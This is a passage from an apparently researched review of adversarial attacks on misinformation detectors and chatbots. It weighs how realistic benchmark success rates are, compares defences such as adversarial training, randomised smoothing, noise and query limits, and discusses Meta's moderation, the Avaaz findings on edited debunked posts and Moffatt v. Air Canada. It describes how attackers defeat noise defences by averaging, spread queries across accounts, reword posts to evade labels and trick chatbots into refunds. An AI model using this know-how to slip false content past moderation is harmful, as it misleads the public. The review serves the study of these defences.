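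The lower range isn't necessarily the true rate either. Automatic similarity scores are rough, so a threshold of 0.98 must reject some good edits along with the bad ones. Searching harder made little difference. Under the same rules, Genetic's search raised success on film reviews only from 10.6% to 12.0%, with more than 160 times as many queries. But all these attacks replaced individual words, and Morris and colleagues leave open how well BERT would handle careful paraphrases.

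The largest of these studies is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered reviews, using nine word-replacement programs. The table compares the originals with all the altered texts and with those from the two programs that appear most often in tests of fake-news detectors:

| | Originals | All altered texts | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK |
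|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers gave the expected label | 89% | 72% | 86% | 71% |
| Readers thought a computer had altered the text | 21% | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| Clarity of meaning (1 to 4) | 3.44 | 2.60 | 2.72 | 2.40 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that people put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But readers also disagreed with the expected label on 11% of the untouched reviews, so the alterations account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points. Results also varied widely between the programs that altered the texts. With two of them, readers gave the expected label only 55% of the time, little better than guessing between positive and negative.

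Readers seem to have spotted most of the altered texts by their clumsy wording. They suspected 87% of the altered texts they found least clear, but only 26% of those they found very clear, close to the 21% of originals they suspected.

These figures probably overstate how often people would notice an altered news story. The participants knew that some texts had been altered and were looking for signs of it, unlike someone scrolling through a feed. The reviews were at most 50 words long, and the researchers deliberately included many in which a program had changed a large share of the words, up to 40%. By contrast, BERT-ATTACK changed only about 1% of the words in the long fake-news articles described earlier. But readers may expect more polished English from a news article than from a restaurant review.

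Attacks written by a language model can still be clumsy. Linguists who compared TREPAT with its rivals found its versions more natural in 59% of decided cases on hyperpartisan news but only 40% on fact-checking, where it sometimes repeated information, as in "their sincerely-held belief beliefs". They agreed less often about naturalness (63% of the time) than about meaning. TREPAT's language model had 7 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so a current one would probably write better.

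### What could an outsider see and try?

Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that BODEGA's visible scores and unlimited queries are unrealistic, because platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation. They think regulation such as the EU's Digital Services Act could change this.

An attack needs many more queries when it can't use the target model's score. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) compares several attack programs on short pairs of sentences. BERT-ATTACK, which uses the score, reduced the target model's accuracy to 5.7% with 16 queries per example. The paper's own program reduced it to 2.0% with 13 queries. HQA-Attack, which uses only the label, reduced it to 1.3% but needed 1,000 queries. If each query were a post, an attacker making 50 posts a day would need 20 days to attack one short text.

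The figure of 50 is uncertain because platforms don't disclose their limits. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion based their estimate of 10 to 100 posts a day on help pages from companies that make social media tools. An attacker with many accounts, like the one Wang and colleagues simulated, could spread the attempts across them, although nearly identical rejected posts might attract attention even if they came from different accounts.

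Platforms also probably update their filters often to keep up with the news. Frequent updates are a serious obstacle for a program like XARELLO, which needs long practice on one detector, but matter much less to someone who rewords a single post and gets it published the same afternoon.

Human review is harder to assess. Przybyła and colleagues point out that people can easily spot many of the altered texts, and they suggest using detectors to decide what human moderators review first, rather than to make final decisions. But if an attack lowers a post's score, moderators may never reach it unless a user reports it.

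BODEGA's attackers can also edit replies in a Twitter thread and evidence from Wikipedia. Przybyła and colleagues defend this by noting that anyone can reply from an anonymous account, and that vandals and hoaxers do edit Wikipedia. The defence is convincing for replies, but a Wikipedia edit has to affect the verdict before other editors remove it, and the benchmark doesn't model that.

Finally, the tests use stand-ins for the detectors that platforms run. BODEGA's four detectors had F-scores of only 0.49 to 0.68 on propaganda before any attack, and a platform would be unwise to let detectors that inaccurate block posts by themselves. However, more accurate detectors were not necessarily harder to fool. Przybyła and colleagues expect other detectors built on BERT to share its weaknesses. Those detectors may also be vulnerable in general, but the poor transfer in earlier experiments suggests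 that a particular wording that fools one detector often won't fool another.

### Does an attacker need to be subtle?

Many researchers have assumed that a good attack must escape human notice. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* argues that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so a practical attack needs correct grammar and unnoticeable changes. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, by contrast, Eger and Benz (2020) consider tampering with letters more realistic than paraphrasing for attacks on social media. They built a benchmark of nine such low-level attacks, including changes based on how words look or sound, and report that RoBERTa fails on them.

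In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have confused several purposes of adversarial examples. They think security work should use security tasks and start from what real attackers want, "instead of developing impractical methods". They released Advbench, a collection of datasets for this purpose, and a simple attack method. Na and colleagues later used Advbench, including its disinformation task, for their attack, which sends the victim no queries in advance.

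Crude attacks make sense when readers don't mind the tampering. Morris and colleagues mention people who download pirated PDFs, who know that someone has altered the file and don't care as long as they can read it. People who already agree with a propagandist may be just as tolerant of strange spelling.

Liu and colleagues, who designed HQA-Attack to produce high-quality examples, reply that the criticism may be reasonable for security but doesn't apply to other uses, such as evaluating models, explaining their behaviour and creating training data. Their argument is strongest for training data. If a program rewrites a negative review so badly that it becomes positive, training on it with the old label teaches the model a mistake. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to BERT's training data, its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly. Adding 825 examples made under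 the stricter rules didn't reduce accuracy, although neither set made the model noticeably harder to attack.

The reply is less convincing for evaluation, at least if the aim is to learn what a filter would let through. In the 2024 competition, TurQUaz's added spaces and lookalike letters fooled the hardened fact-checking detector as often as TextTrojaners' word replacements did. TurQUaz's changes also needed about a fifth as many queries and preserved the meaning of far more texts. A test limited to fluent synonyms would have missed this attack.

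A crude attack that fools a detector can still fail with readers. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues note that readers may refuse to engage with a message that looks distorted, an effect their competition didn't measure. Dyrmishi and colleagues go further and argue that fake news must seem to be written by a person to pose a real threat. Their example, an altered story about "Donald Hobo", would fail mainly because it no longer names anyone real. It therefore seems essential for a propagandist to preserve the message, but perhaps not to hide the edits.

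Real attackers can also drop a rejected story and write a different false one, whereas attacks in benchmarks must stay close to the original text. Researchers exclude this option because the original label might not apply to a new story, so someone would have to check each one by hand.

### Which way the published rates err

Most of these simplifications make attacks look more successful than they would be in use, but some have the opposite effect:

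| Feature of the tests | Likely effect on success rates |
|---|---|
| Texts that have lost their meaning count as successes | Too high, especially for fact-checking |
| No reader has to find the text believable | Too high for short, heavily altered texts; probably less so for long articles |
| The attacker sees a score and can make many queries | Too high |
| The detector never changes | Too high, mainly for attacks prepared over a long period |
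| Nobody reviews the detector's decisions | Too high if reviewers see posts that the detector passed; otherwise little effect |
| The attacker must stay close to a given text | Too low |
| The test excludes crude changes | Too low |

No study has measured all these effects together, so nobody can use a laboratory success rate to estimate the rate on a real platform. The TREPAT experiments came closest because they combined a limit of 50 queries with human judges. But the attacker could still see the score, and the judges only chose the better of two versions.

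Attacking a live platform would give a more direct answer. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion reject this because it would be illegal in most countries and break the platforms' terms of use, and because every successful attack could expose the public to more misinformation. Liu and colleagues tested HQA-Attack on commercial services from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, which return a label without publishing the text. These tests use real products, but they can't show how a social network's own filter, posting limits and moderators would work together, which only the platforms could test safely.

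## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training adds attacked texts, with their correct labels, to the examples a model learns from. In its general form, the developer looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over *x′* in *S*(*x*ᵢ) of *L*(θ; *x′*, *y*ᵢ) ]

Here *x*ᵢ is a training text and *y*ᵢ its correct label. *S*(*x*ᵢ) is the set of altered versions the developer considers, and the loss *L* grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. The inner step finds the version of each text with the highest loss under the current model, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce that loss. Suppose a detector gives the correct label, "not credible", a probability of 0.83 for the radioactive-dust headline, and 0.70 and 0.46 for two rewrites. With the usual loss, −log of the probability, the losses are 0.19,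 0.36 and 0.78, so the next adjustment uses the second rewrite.

The training protects only against changes like those in *S*. A model that has learned to ignore synonym swaps may have learned nothing about misspellings. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) tested adversarial training on a BERT model that classifies short sentences from film reviews. After the training, the model withstood 5.7% of TextFooler's attacks, up from 4.8%, but only 10.1% of DeepWordBug's misspelling attacks, down from 18.6%. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences also fell, from 92.4% to 88.4%. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) also warns that adversarially trained models often fail against attacks missing from their training. The hardened detector that BeamAttack defeated and the retrained negotiation agent that still lost to white-box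 attacks both fit this pattern.

To resist changes in style, a fake-news detector has to train on fully rewritten articles. SheepDog used a predefined set of rewriting instructions. *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes AdStyle, which searches for tones that confuse the current detector. In each of ten rounds, AdStyle gives GPT-3.5 earlier rewriting instructions, each with a score for how much it confused the detector, and GPT-3.5 generates 30 new ones. AdStyle tests these on 30 articles, keeps three that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another, and rewrites the training set with them. One early instruction asked for "a sarcastic and mocking tone", and a later one for "a malevolent and apocalyptic tone".

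Park and colleagues tested the detectors on articles rewritten in the style of four news outlets. They report the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake article as more suspicious than a random true one (0.5 is guessing):

| Training data | Ordinary detector | SheepDog | AdStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.855 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| PolitiFact, 10% of the articles | 0.611 | 0.653 | 0.783 |
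| GossipCop | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| COVID-19 posts | 0.874 | 0.963 | 0.972 |

AdStyle helped most when training data was scarce. It also scored slightly higher than the ordinary detector on unaltered PolitiFact articles (0.946 against 0.936). GPT-3.5 generated the rewrites for both training and testing, but AdStyle still scored higher than SheepDog when Gemini-Pro generated the test articles instead (0.912 against 0.890). AdStyle's main drawback is that training uses three instructions in each of ten rounds, so every training article must be rewritten 30 times, or about 190,000 rewrites for GossipCop.

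*MANTIS* (2026) follows the min-max formula more literally. GPT-5-mini writes six versions of each article, varying the writing style, the emotional tone and whether the text informs readers or urges them to engage and share. At each step, the detector trains on the original and on whichever version currently has the highest loss. The table shows how often at least one of three test rewrites overturned a correct verdict:

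| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| SheepDog | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| AdSent | 8.6% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1, trained on originals only | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| MANTIS (Llama 3.1) | 7.5% | 5.1% |

SheepDog learned to ignore sober and sensational tones, but its F1 on PolitiFact fell from 87.7 to 75.8 when rewrites changed how articles addressed readers. On GossipCop, more than half of MANTIS's advantage over RoBERTa came from using a larger model, since Llama 3.1 did much better than RoBERTa even without rewrites. Choosing the hardest version also mattered, since the GossipCop figure with a randomly chosen one was 9.0%, almost the same as with no rewrites.

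MANTIS had the advantage of training on the same kinds of rewrite that appeared in the test. On four sets of rewrites made by SheepDog's method, it beat AdSent on two and lost on the other two. Its lead over AdSent on PolitiFact is about one article. But MANTIS takes much less computing time to run. AdSent has to rewrite every article before judging it, which took 14 GPU-hours on a Chinese test set, compared with 0.17 for MANTIS.

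These methods teach a detector to ignore presentation, so they don't help it recognise a false story that was professionally written from the start. *RADAR* (2026) trains a detector against a program that alters facts while keeping a neutral news style, and gives both access to real news reports. The detector generally improved from round to round, and there is some early evidence that the improvement carries over to fake news from a different generator.

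### Cleaning the text first

A platform can also try to undo alterations before the text reaches the detector. For look-alike characters, it needs only a table that maps each one to an ordinary letter, turning "ca||" back into "call". Liu and colleagues note in their survey of fact-checking that attackers can take look-alikes from a published Unicode list. Defenders can use the same list. The table takes almost no computing time, but it can garble genuine foreign words, such as a Russian name in Cyrillic, and it does nothing about replaced words.

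Spelling correction is less reliable because the program has to guess the intended word. In *SHIELD*'s tests, a corrector called ScRNN raised BERT's average accuracy across three datasets from 29% to only 32% under DeepWordBug's misspellings. On film reviews, it lowered accuracy from 20% to 11%. A corrector can also replace an unfamiliar name with a common word, which could distort a factual claim.

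Another method gives all the words in a group of synonyms the same code. If "approaching", "coming" and "nearing" share a code, swapping one for another cannot affect the detector. But the detector also can't distinguish between them, so if "hysteria" shared a code with "concern", the loaded word in the propaganda sentence would be lost. Smaller groups preserve more of these differences but leave the attacker more swaps that work.

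Gupta and colleagues trained a language model, ATINTER, on pairs of texts to turn TextFooler's altered versions back into the originals and leave unaltered texts alone. On short news items, the share of TextFooler's attacks that failed rose from 18% to 73%, and accuracy on unaltered items hardly changed (94.7% against 94.9%). On textual entailment, which resembles fact-checking, the share rose only from 1% to 16%. On film reviews, ATINTER gave almost no protection against an attack that takes its substitute words from BERT. It also took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD.

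### Models that vary their answers

Search programs are designed for a victim model that stays the same from one query to the next. *SHIELD* describes an early defence that makes the model's scoring vary between queries. It replaces a network's last layer with five small ones, trained to rely on different features of the text. The final score is a weighted mixture of their outputs, and the weights depend partly on the text and partly on chance. An attacker who deletes "shocking" and then "secret" therefore gets scores from two different mixtures, and may misjudge which word matters more to the model.

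In the paper's own tests, SHIELD raised BERT's average accuracy under three attacks from 31% to 58%. It increased the number of parameters by about 8% and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered text. It offered little protection against the paraphrasing program SCPN, which doesn't use scores and so isn't affected by misleading ones.

Gupta and colleagues later found that SHIELD helped much less. Both teams attacked BERT with TextFooler on the same film reviews. In the original paper, accuracy under attack rose from 8% to 26%, but in the later test the share of failed attacks rose only from 10.7% to 12.1%, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by two points. One possible reason is that the original team tuned SHIELD against TextFooler and reported its best single model.

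Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, propose a simpler method, AdvFooler, which adds random noise to the numbers passing between a network's layers. They compared it with other defences for BERT, including FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that alters word vectors instead of words. RanMASK and SAFER let many altered copies of a text vote on its label. The table shows accuracy before and under a TextFooler attack, and the time needed to classify the unaltered film reviews:

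| Defence | News, unaltered | News, attacked | Film reviews, unaltered | Film reviews, attacked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 36.8% | 92.1% | 11.9% | 75 s |
| FreeLB | 95.1% | 49.9% | 92.3% | 28.9% | 75 s |
| AdvFooler | 93.7% | 50.1% | 91.9% | 49.1% | 77 s |
| RanMASK | 90.1% | 54.6% | 92.6% | 35.8% | 1,752 s |
| SAFER | 94.4% | 46.7% | 92.1% | 50.5% | 1,772 s |

AdvFooler looks like the best bargain here, but TextFooler submits each version of a text only once and takes the score at face value.

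### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows that the scores contain random noise can submit the same text several times and average the results. *ADS-C* (2026) states that repetition can undo any defence that draws new noise for each query. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging would give the attacker roughly the original importance scores, but they did not test AdvFooler against this attack.

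In the invented detector's headline, deleting "shocking" gave a score of 0.43 and deleting "secret" gave 0.60. If the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each score, an attacker who tests each deletion once will rank the two words wrongly about 27% of the time. Averaging 25 submissions of each divides the noise by √25, or 5, so the ranking is wrong only about once in 750 attempts. But this takes 50 queries instead of two, so noise is much more useful on a platform that also limits submissions.

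Testing a defence only against attackers who ignore it tends to inflate its results, as *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) explains. Such a test shows that the defence disrupts existing attack programs, but wording that fools the model may still exist and be easy to find another way. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) demonstrates this with an attack that defeats image classifiers that choose at random among several networks. It also notes that researchers broke thirteen published defences in 2020 by tailoring an attack to each, even though most of the defences' developers had tried tailored attacks themselves.

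Tailored attacks have been less successful in one test on text. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, randomised the text itself, for example by swapping synonyms, inserting adverbs or translating it into another language and back. Doing this once made more than half of the adversarial examples fail. When they adapted the attacks to allow for the randomness, the success rate barely rose. This is encouraging, though another attacker might find a better adaptation.

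### Proof instead of testing

*Certified robustness* means there is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the decision on a particular text, whatever the attacker knows. The usual method is *randomised smoothing*, in which a classifier labels many randomly altered copies of the text and the most common label becomes the decision.

The radioactive-dust headline has ten words. Suppose that each copy shows three of them and masks the rest, which gives 120 copies, and that 100 of these produce the vote "not credible". An attacker who replaces one word affects only the 36 copies that show it. Even if all 36 votes were "not credible" and now switch, 64 of the 120 remain, so no single replacement can change the result. If the attacker replaces two words, 64 copies show at least one of them. That is more than half, so the method can't guarantee anything against two replacements, even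 if the original vote was unanimous.

The guarantee covers more replaced words when each copy shows less of the text. If each copy of a long text shows a share *r* of the words, about (1 − *r*)^*d* of the copies contain none of *d* replaced words, and the guarantee requires that figure to stay above one half. It can therefore cover at most one replaced word when copies show 30% of the text, six at 10% and thirteen at 5%. BERT-ATTACK replaced about ten words in the average fake-news article, and TextFooler replaced about a hundred. A certificate against ten replacements would need a detector that can judge an article from about one word in fifteen.

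Hiding words lowers accuracy, especially in short texts. RanMASK, which masks words, lost five percentage points on news items but nothing on the longer film reviews. Its voting also made classification about 23 times slower. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) describes a related defence, without a certificate, that takes a vote among the predictions for 30 random samples of a text. On attacked film reviews, its median accuracy over 100 trials was above 80%. But when Gupta and colleagues tried it on entailment, accuracy on unaltered examples fell from 83.5% to 41.4%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. In entailment, removing one word from a claim or its evidence can change the right answer. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general reason for such losses by showing that some levels of noise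 shrink the range of classifiers a smoothed model can represent.

SAFER's copies replace words with random entries from a synonym list, and its certificate covers only swaps from that list. It may cover replacing "approaching" with "coming", but it does not cover "A radioactive cloud is on its way after a blaze at a power station in Ukraine", which changes the number and order of the words and uses some that no synonym list would link to the originals. *AdaptDel* (2025) smooths by deleting words, an approach that can also cover insertions and deletions, but a full rephrasing would still take far more edits than a typical certificate allows.

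A masking certificate has the opposite problem, because it covers every replacement, including those that reverse the meaning. If it protects the headline against any one-word change, the detector must give the same verdict when "approaching" becomes "receding". A fact-checking system should change its verdict when someone changes a year, so certifying it this way would guarantee over-stability.

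### Restricting what the attacker can learn and do

Some of the easiest defences to deploy leave the model unchanged. For example, if a platform hides the model's scores, an attacker has to use a hard-label search, which can take many times more queries. Hiding scores doesn't reduce accuracy, but it gives honest users less information about why the platform blocked a post. It also doesn't stop attacks prepared on a surrogate model, or paraphrases that the attacker writes without feedback.

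Limits on submissions work well against word-by-word searches. Attacks in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (2024) used between about 100 and 330 queries per text on average. The limit has to be well below those figures, since TREPAT got 30% of news articles past a detector with only 50 tries. Because an attacker can use many accounts, the platform would also need to look for near-copies of rejected posts across accounts. That will sometimes catch people who are just correcting a typo.

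Programs that flag attacked texts are also vulnerable to attack. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack that adds words to a text so that such a program raises an alarm even though the classifier still labels the text correctly. Depending on the program, detection accuracy fell by an average of 26 to 48 percentage points, while the classifier's accuracy changed by less than three. An attacker could use this to flood moderators with false alarms.

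Regularly updating a model makes it less worthwhile for attackers to spend a long time practising on one version. But each update requires training and testing, and a post that has already got through stays up unless the platform checks it again.

Sending uncertain cases to people would catch many simple attacks, because most search programs stop as soon as the label flips, which tends to leave the score near the threshold. If moderators saw every text scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, they would see "surprising secret report", at 0.475, and the reworded propaganda sentence. An attacker who knows the range can keep searching until the score leaves it. Restyling can also make a detector confidently wrong. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) found that language models used as detectors did worse than chance under the most damaging rewrites, and it advises against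 using their confidence to decide which restyled texts to trust. Moderators therefore also need to check a random sample of the posts that the detector passes with high confidence. Wei and colleagues call for human checking that others can audit, and for tests that measure risk under a stated attacker budget.

### Chatbots that act on someone's behalf

If a chatbot can spend money or change records, its operator can limit the damage from an attack without making the model harder to fool. For example, ordinary program code can block refunds above a fixed amount, even if the chatbot has agreed to them. The operator also needs to limit the total refunded, or an attacker could collect many refunds just below the threshold.

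In the negotiation that the attacker won 9 to 2, a rule against accepting fewer than four points would have blocked the agent's final choice. But without a deal, the agent would have scored zero instead of two. The rule would help only if it made the agent resume bargaining or ask its owner what to do. It would also block some poor deals that are better than none.

Asking a person to confirm an action lets them stop a mistake before it happens. For a payment, the program should show the recipient and amount from the command it is about to carry out, since the chatbot's own summary may repeat its misunderstanding. The person who confirms also has to be the one who would bear the loss. A customer who has tricked a shop's chatbot into an undeserved refund will confirm it, so the shop has to approve it instead. Confirmation helps less when a user believes a scam notice and has asked the assistant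 to pay, unless the program also gives a reason for doubt. Each request takes time, and people who see too many may stop reading them, so operators have to reserve confirmation for payments, cancellations and other actions that are hard to reverse.

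## What would failure mean in deployment?

In 2026, what a platform lets its detectors decide varies from country to country, even within one company.

### What happens to a false post

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes, according to its *Community Notes PAO* page, updated in June 2026. Other falsehoods stay up, and how Meta handles them depends on the country.

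In the United States, volunteers write *community notes*, short comments that add context to a post. Meta publishes a note only when contributors who usually disagree both find it helpful. In other countries, independent fact-checkers rate posts through a process described in Meta's *How fact-checking works*. Software picks out posts that are likely to be false, using signals such as how people respond to them. Meta may show those posts lower in people's feeds until a fact-checker has reviewed them. If the fact-checker rates a post false, Meta adds a notice and shows the post to far fewer people. In Poland, where the radioactive-dust messages circulated in 2020, the fact-checkers are Demagog and AFP Polska, according to XYZ's *Meta's fact-checking U-turn*.

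Outside the United States, software can demote a post before any person has judged it. Fact-checkers also look for posts on their own, so they may still find a false post that the software missed.

This arrangement may not last. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, cites press reports in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that the company renewed its fact-checking contracts for 2026 with less money. In September, Meta began testing community notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Loupia (2026) reports in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* that the public can't see the notes during the test and that fact-checking continues for now. Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that Meta has suggested its work with fact-checkers could end.

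Where volunteers' notes have replaced fact-checkers, someone who posts a falsehood has much less to evade. The news site Indicator looked at Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025 and found a note on only 3.0%. On X, which pioneered the system, the figure was 20.5%. Meta replied that it now puts notes on twice as many posts a day as it labelled under the old US programme, so volunteers may be correcting different claims. Notes can also arrive long after most people would have seen the post. On X, they took 14 days on average to appear in 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

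Meta is automating more of the rest of its moderation. RTÉ quotes a company statement that AI systems will take over work from outside contractors, including in areas "where adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as scams. Meta says people will still review content. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports internal criticism that the change is too fast and that the models have blocked or hidden harmless posts.

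Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to publish transparency reports twice a year. Since the Act counts demotion as moderation, those reports should cover software that only lowers a post's rank. Meta's report under the EU's code on disinformation for the second half of 2025 covers subjects such as election preparations and labels on AI-made advertisements. Such reports help outsiders follow a platform's policies, but an overall error rate wouldn't separate posts reworded to escape detection from ordinary misses.

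### A million posts a day

Rewording would change the totals on a hypothetical platform where users publish a million posts a day and 1% of them, or 10,000, are false. The detector catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000, all assumed for simplicity to be true.

Now suppose that authors reword half of the false posts. The detector would have caught 4,500 of those 5,000, and 30% of the 4,500 slip through, which adds 1,350 misses. The operator could respond by lowering the threshold for flagging a post. The last column assumes that this recovers all the lost catches but doubles the wrong flags:

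| | No rewording | Half of false posts reworded | Threshold then lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts caught | 9,000 | 7,650 | 9,000 |
| False posts missed | 1,000 | 2,350 | 1,000 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 76.5% | 90% |
| True posts flagged | 19,800 | 19,800 | 39,600 |
| Share of flagged posts that are false | 31% | 28% | 19% |

Even without an attack, more than two-thirds of the flagged posts are true, because true posts are so much more common. After an attack, lowering the threshold flags almost 15 extra true posts for every false one it recovers. If moderators spend two minutes checking each flagged post, their work rises from 960 hours a day to 1,620. If the platform acts without checking, it harms people who posted something true.

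That second outcome also raises a legal question. Koenders and colleagues cite a policy study in which Marsden and Meyer say that any restriction on speech must be the least restrictive way of reaching its goal. An operator who doubles the number of wrong flags to recover 1,350 posts would struggle to show that no milder measure would work.

The number of misses follows from a short formula:

misses = *F* × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × *w* × *s*]

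*F* is the number of false posts, *c* is the usual catch rate, *w* is the share of false posts that authors reword, and *s* is the share of reworded posts that escape detection, among those that would otherwise have been caught. The example uses *c* = 0.9, *w* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.3. Laboratory studies estimate *s*, and 30% is close to the best result for news articles with 50 tries. These studies don't measure *w*, which affects the number of misses as much as *s* does. If authors reworded only 5% of the false posts, misses would rise from 1,000 to 1,135, and the operator might not notice.

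Real figures for wrong flags are hard to compare with those of the invented platform, which wrongly flags about 2%. Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. But that figure counts removals under all of Meta's rules and leaves out posts that it only demoted. It also covers hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. Meta adds that a bug briefly more than doubled false positives at the end of 2025, so a sudden doubling can happen without an attacker.

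### Burying a true report

An attacker may also want the detector to flag a true report, and can attempt this without changing the report's text. Meta's software takes into account whether users flag a post as false and whether comments express disbelief. A group that wanted to hide an accurate report of a fire at a power plant could coordinate to flag it or post many comments doubting it. Meta may well discount coordinated flags, and the evidence that such a campaign could work comes from the laboratory tests of malicious comments.

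The demotion would last only until a fact-checker reviewed the post, but a few hours may be all the attacker needs if the post warns of a fire or a change of polling place. The demotion would harm the author and, more seriously, readers who would have acted on the warning.

Such an attack would barely change the platform's statistics. If a campaign got 200 more true reports flagged each day on the invented platform, wrong flags would rise from 19,800 to 20,000, or about 1%. Because the totals would look normal, operators would have to look at which posts the detector flags and who complained about them.

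The Oversight Board warns that networks of accounts working together could also turn community notes into a means of manipulation. It advises Meta not to introduce the notes at first in countries with a history of large disinformation networks. A misleading note on a true report could be worse than a demotion, because readers would think people with opposing views had agreed on the note. The Board had only a few confidential figures on how Meta's notes perform, so this is a reasoned warning, not a finding that such manipulation has happened.

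### Edited copies that escaped their labels

The best-documented evasion on a real platform is much cruder than laboratory attacks. The campaign group Avaaz looked for copies of claims that Facebook's fact-checking partners had already debunked. In *How Facebook's AI is failing American voters ahead of Election Day* (2020), it reported that 42% of the fact-checked misinformation it analysed had no label. It also found 738 unlabelled posts with variations on debunked content. It estimated that people had viewed these posts 142 million times, an average of about 190,000 views per post.

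The variation was often trivial. Avaaz lists a new background image, a crop, a small change to the post, or a meme's text typed out. MPR News' *Tiny changes let false claims about COVID-19, voting evade Facebook fact checks* (2020) adds a change of font. One debunked claim was that voters needed several stamps to mail a ballot, which could have put some people off voting. Avaaz gave Facebook its evidence on 1 October 2020. Six days later, Facebook had labelled 4% of the 738 posts, 3% seemed to be gone, and 93% were still up without a label.

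Avaaz was campaigning for Facebook to label every variation, and the view counts are its own estimates. But CNN (2020) verified several of the examples. The magazine CJR separately found 23 copies of one meme, only two of which carried a fact-check. The differences were a white border down one side and, on some copies, a line crediting an online forum.

Neither study shows how many of the changes were deliberate. Avaaz's campaign director said that the pages were tweaking posts to get around Facebook's policies, and some probably were. But a white border could just as easily come from someone taking a screenshot, and a credit line from someone acknowledging a source. The 142 million views are therefore views of altered copies, and can't be used to measure the reach of attacks.

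Most of these edits also got past software that works differently from a detector. A detector classifies a new text by whether it looks false, while Facebook's labelling software compared each post with posts that fact-checkers had already rated. Changing a post's background defeats this comparison, so an attacker does not need to find out which words the software associates with false news.

In a 2021 study of Europe, Avaaz found 51 copies and slight variations of debunked claims, with about 808,000 interactions in total. Of the 51, 63% had no warning label. The study is smaller than the first, but it suggests that Facebook still hadn't solved the problem a year later.

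Meta accepts part of this gap in its current rules. It puts notices on posts that are identical or almost identical to one that a fact-checker has rated, but generally not on posts that make a similar claim in other words. Meta explains that a small difference in phrasing can change whether a claim is true, which is a sound reason, as the altered film date in the benchmark tests shows. But under this policy, anyone who rewords a debunked claim will usually avoid the notice, without needing any queries or an attack program.

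There is little public evidence of attackers using the more sophisticated method, tuning wording to a particular detector. Wei and colleagues list about a dozen studies in which researchers disguised misleading texts or tuned them against detection systems, but these are experiments. In its summary of the influence operations it disrupted in late 2025 and early 2026, Meta describes invented political scientists, accounts that amplified their posts, and AI-generated content posing as local news, but mentions no rewording aimed at a classifier. This is weak evidence that such rewording didn't occur, since a platform would have trouble spotting a post that had fooled its detector.

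### When a chatbot misinforms a customer

The documented harm from dialogue systems, too, comes mainly from ordinary mistakes. The clearest case on who is liable is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Its answer linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused to refund the difference between that price and the reduced fare.

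To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had been negligent in making it, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

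Nobody attacked Air Canada's chatbot, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, so it is impossible to say whether the same question in other words would have drawn the right answer. The decision is relevant to attacks because it required the customer to have reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. A customer whose clumsy phrasing triggered a false promise would be in much the same position as Moffatt, and the company would probably have to pay. Someone who tried fifty phrasings until the chatbot promised a refund could hardly claim to have relied on the answer in good faith. The tribunal did not consider that situation, and if a chatbot could issue refunds itself, the money would be paid out before any tribunal heard the case.

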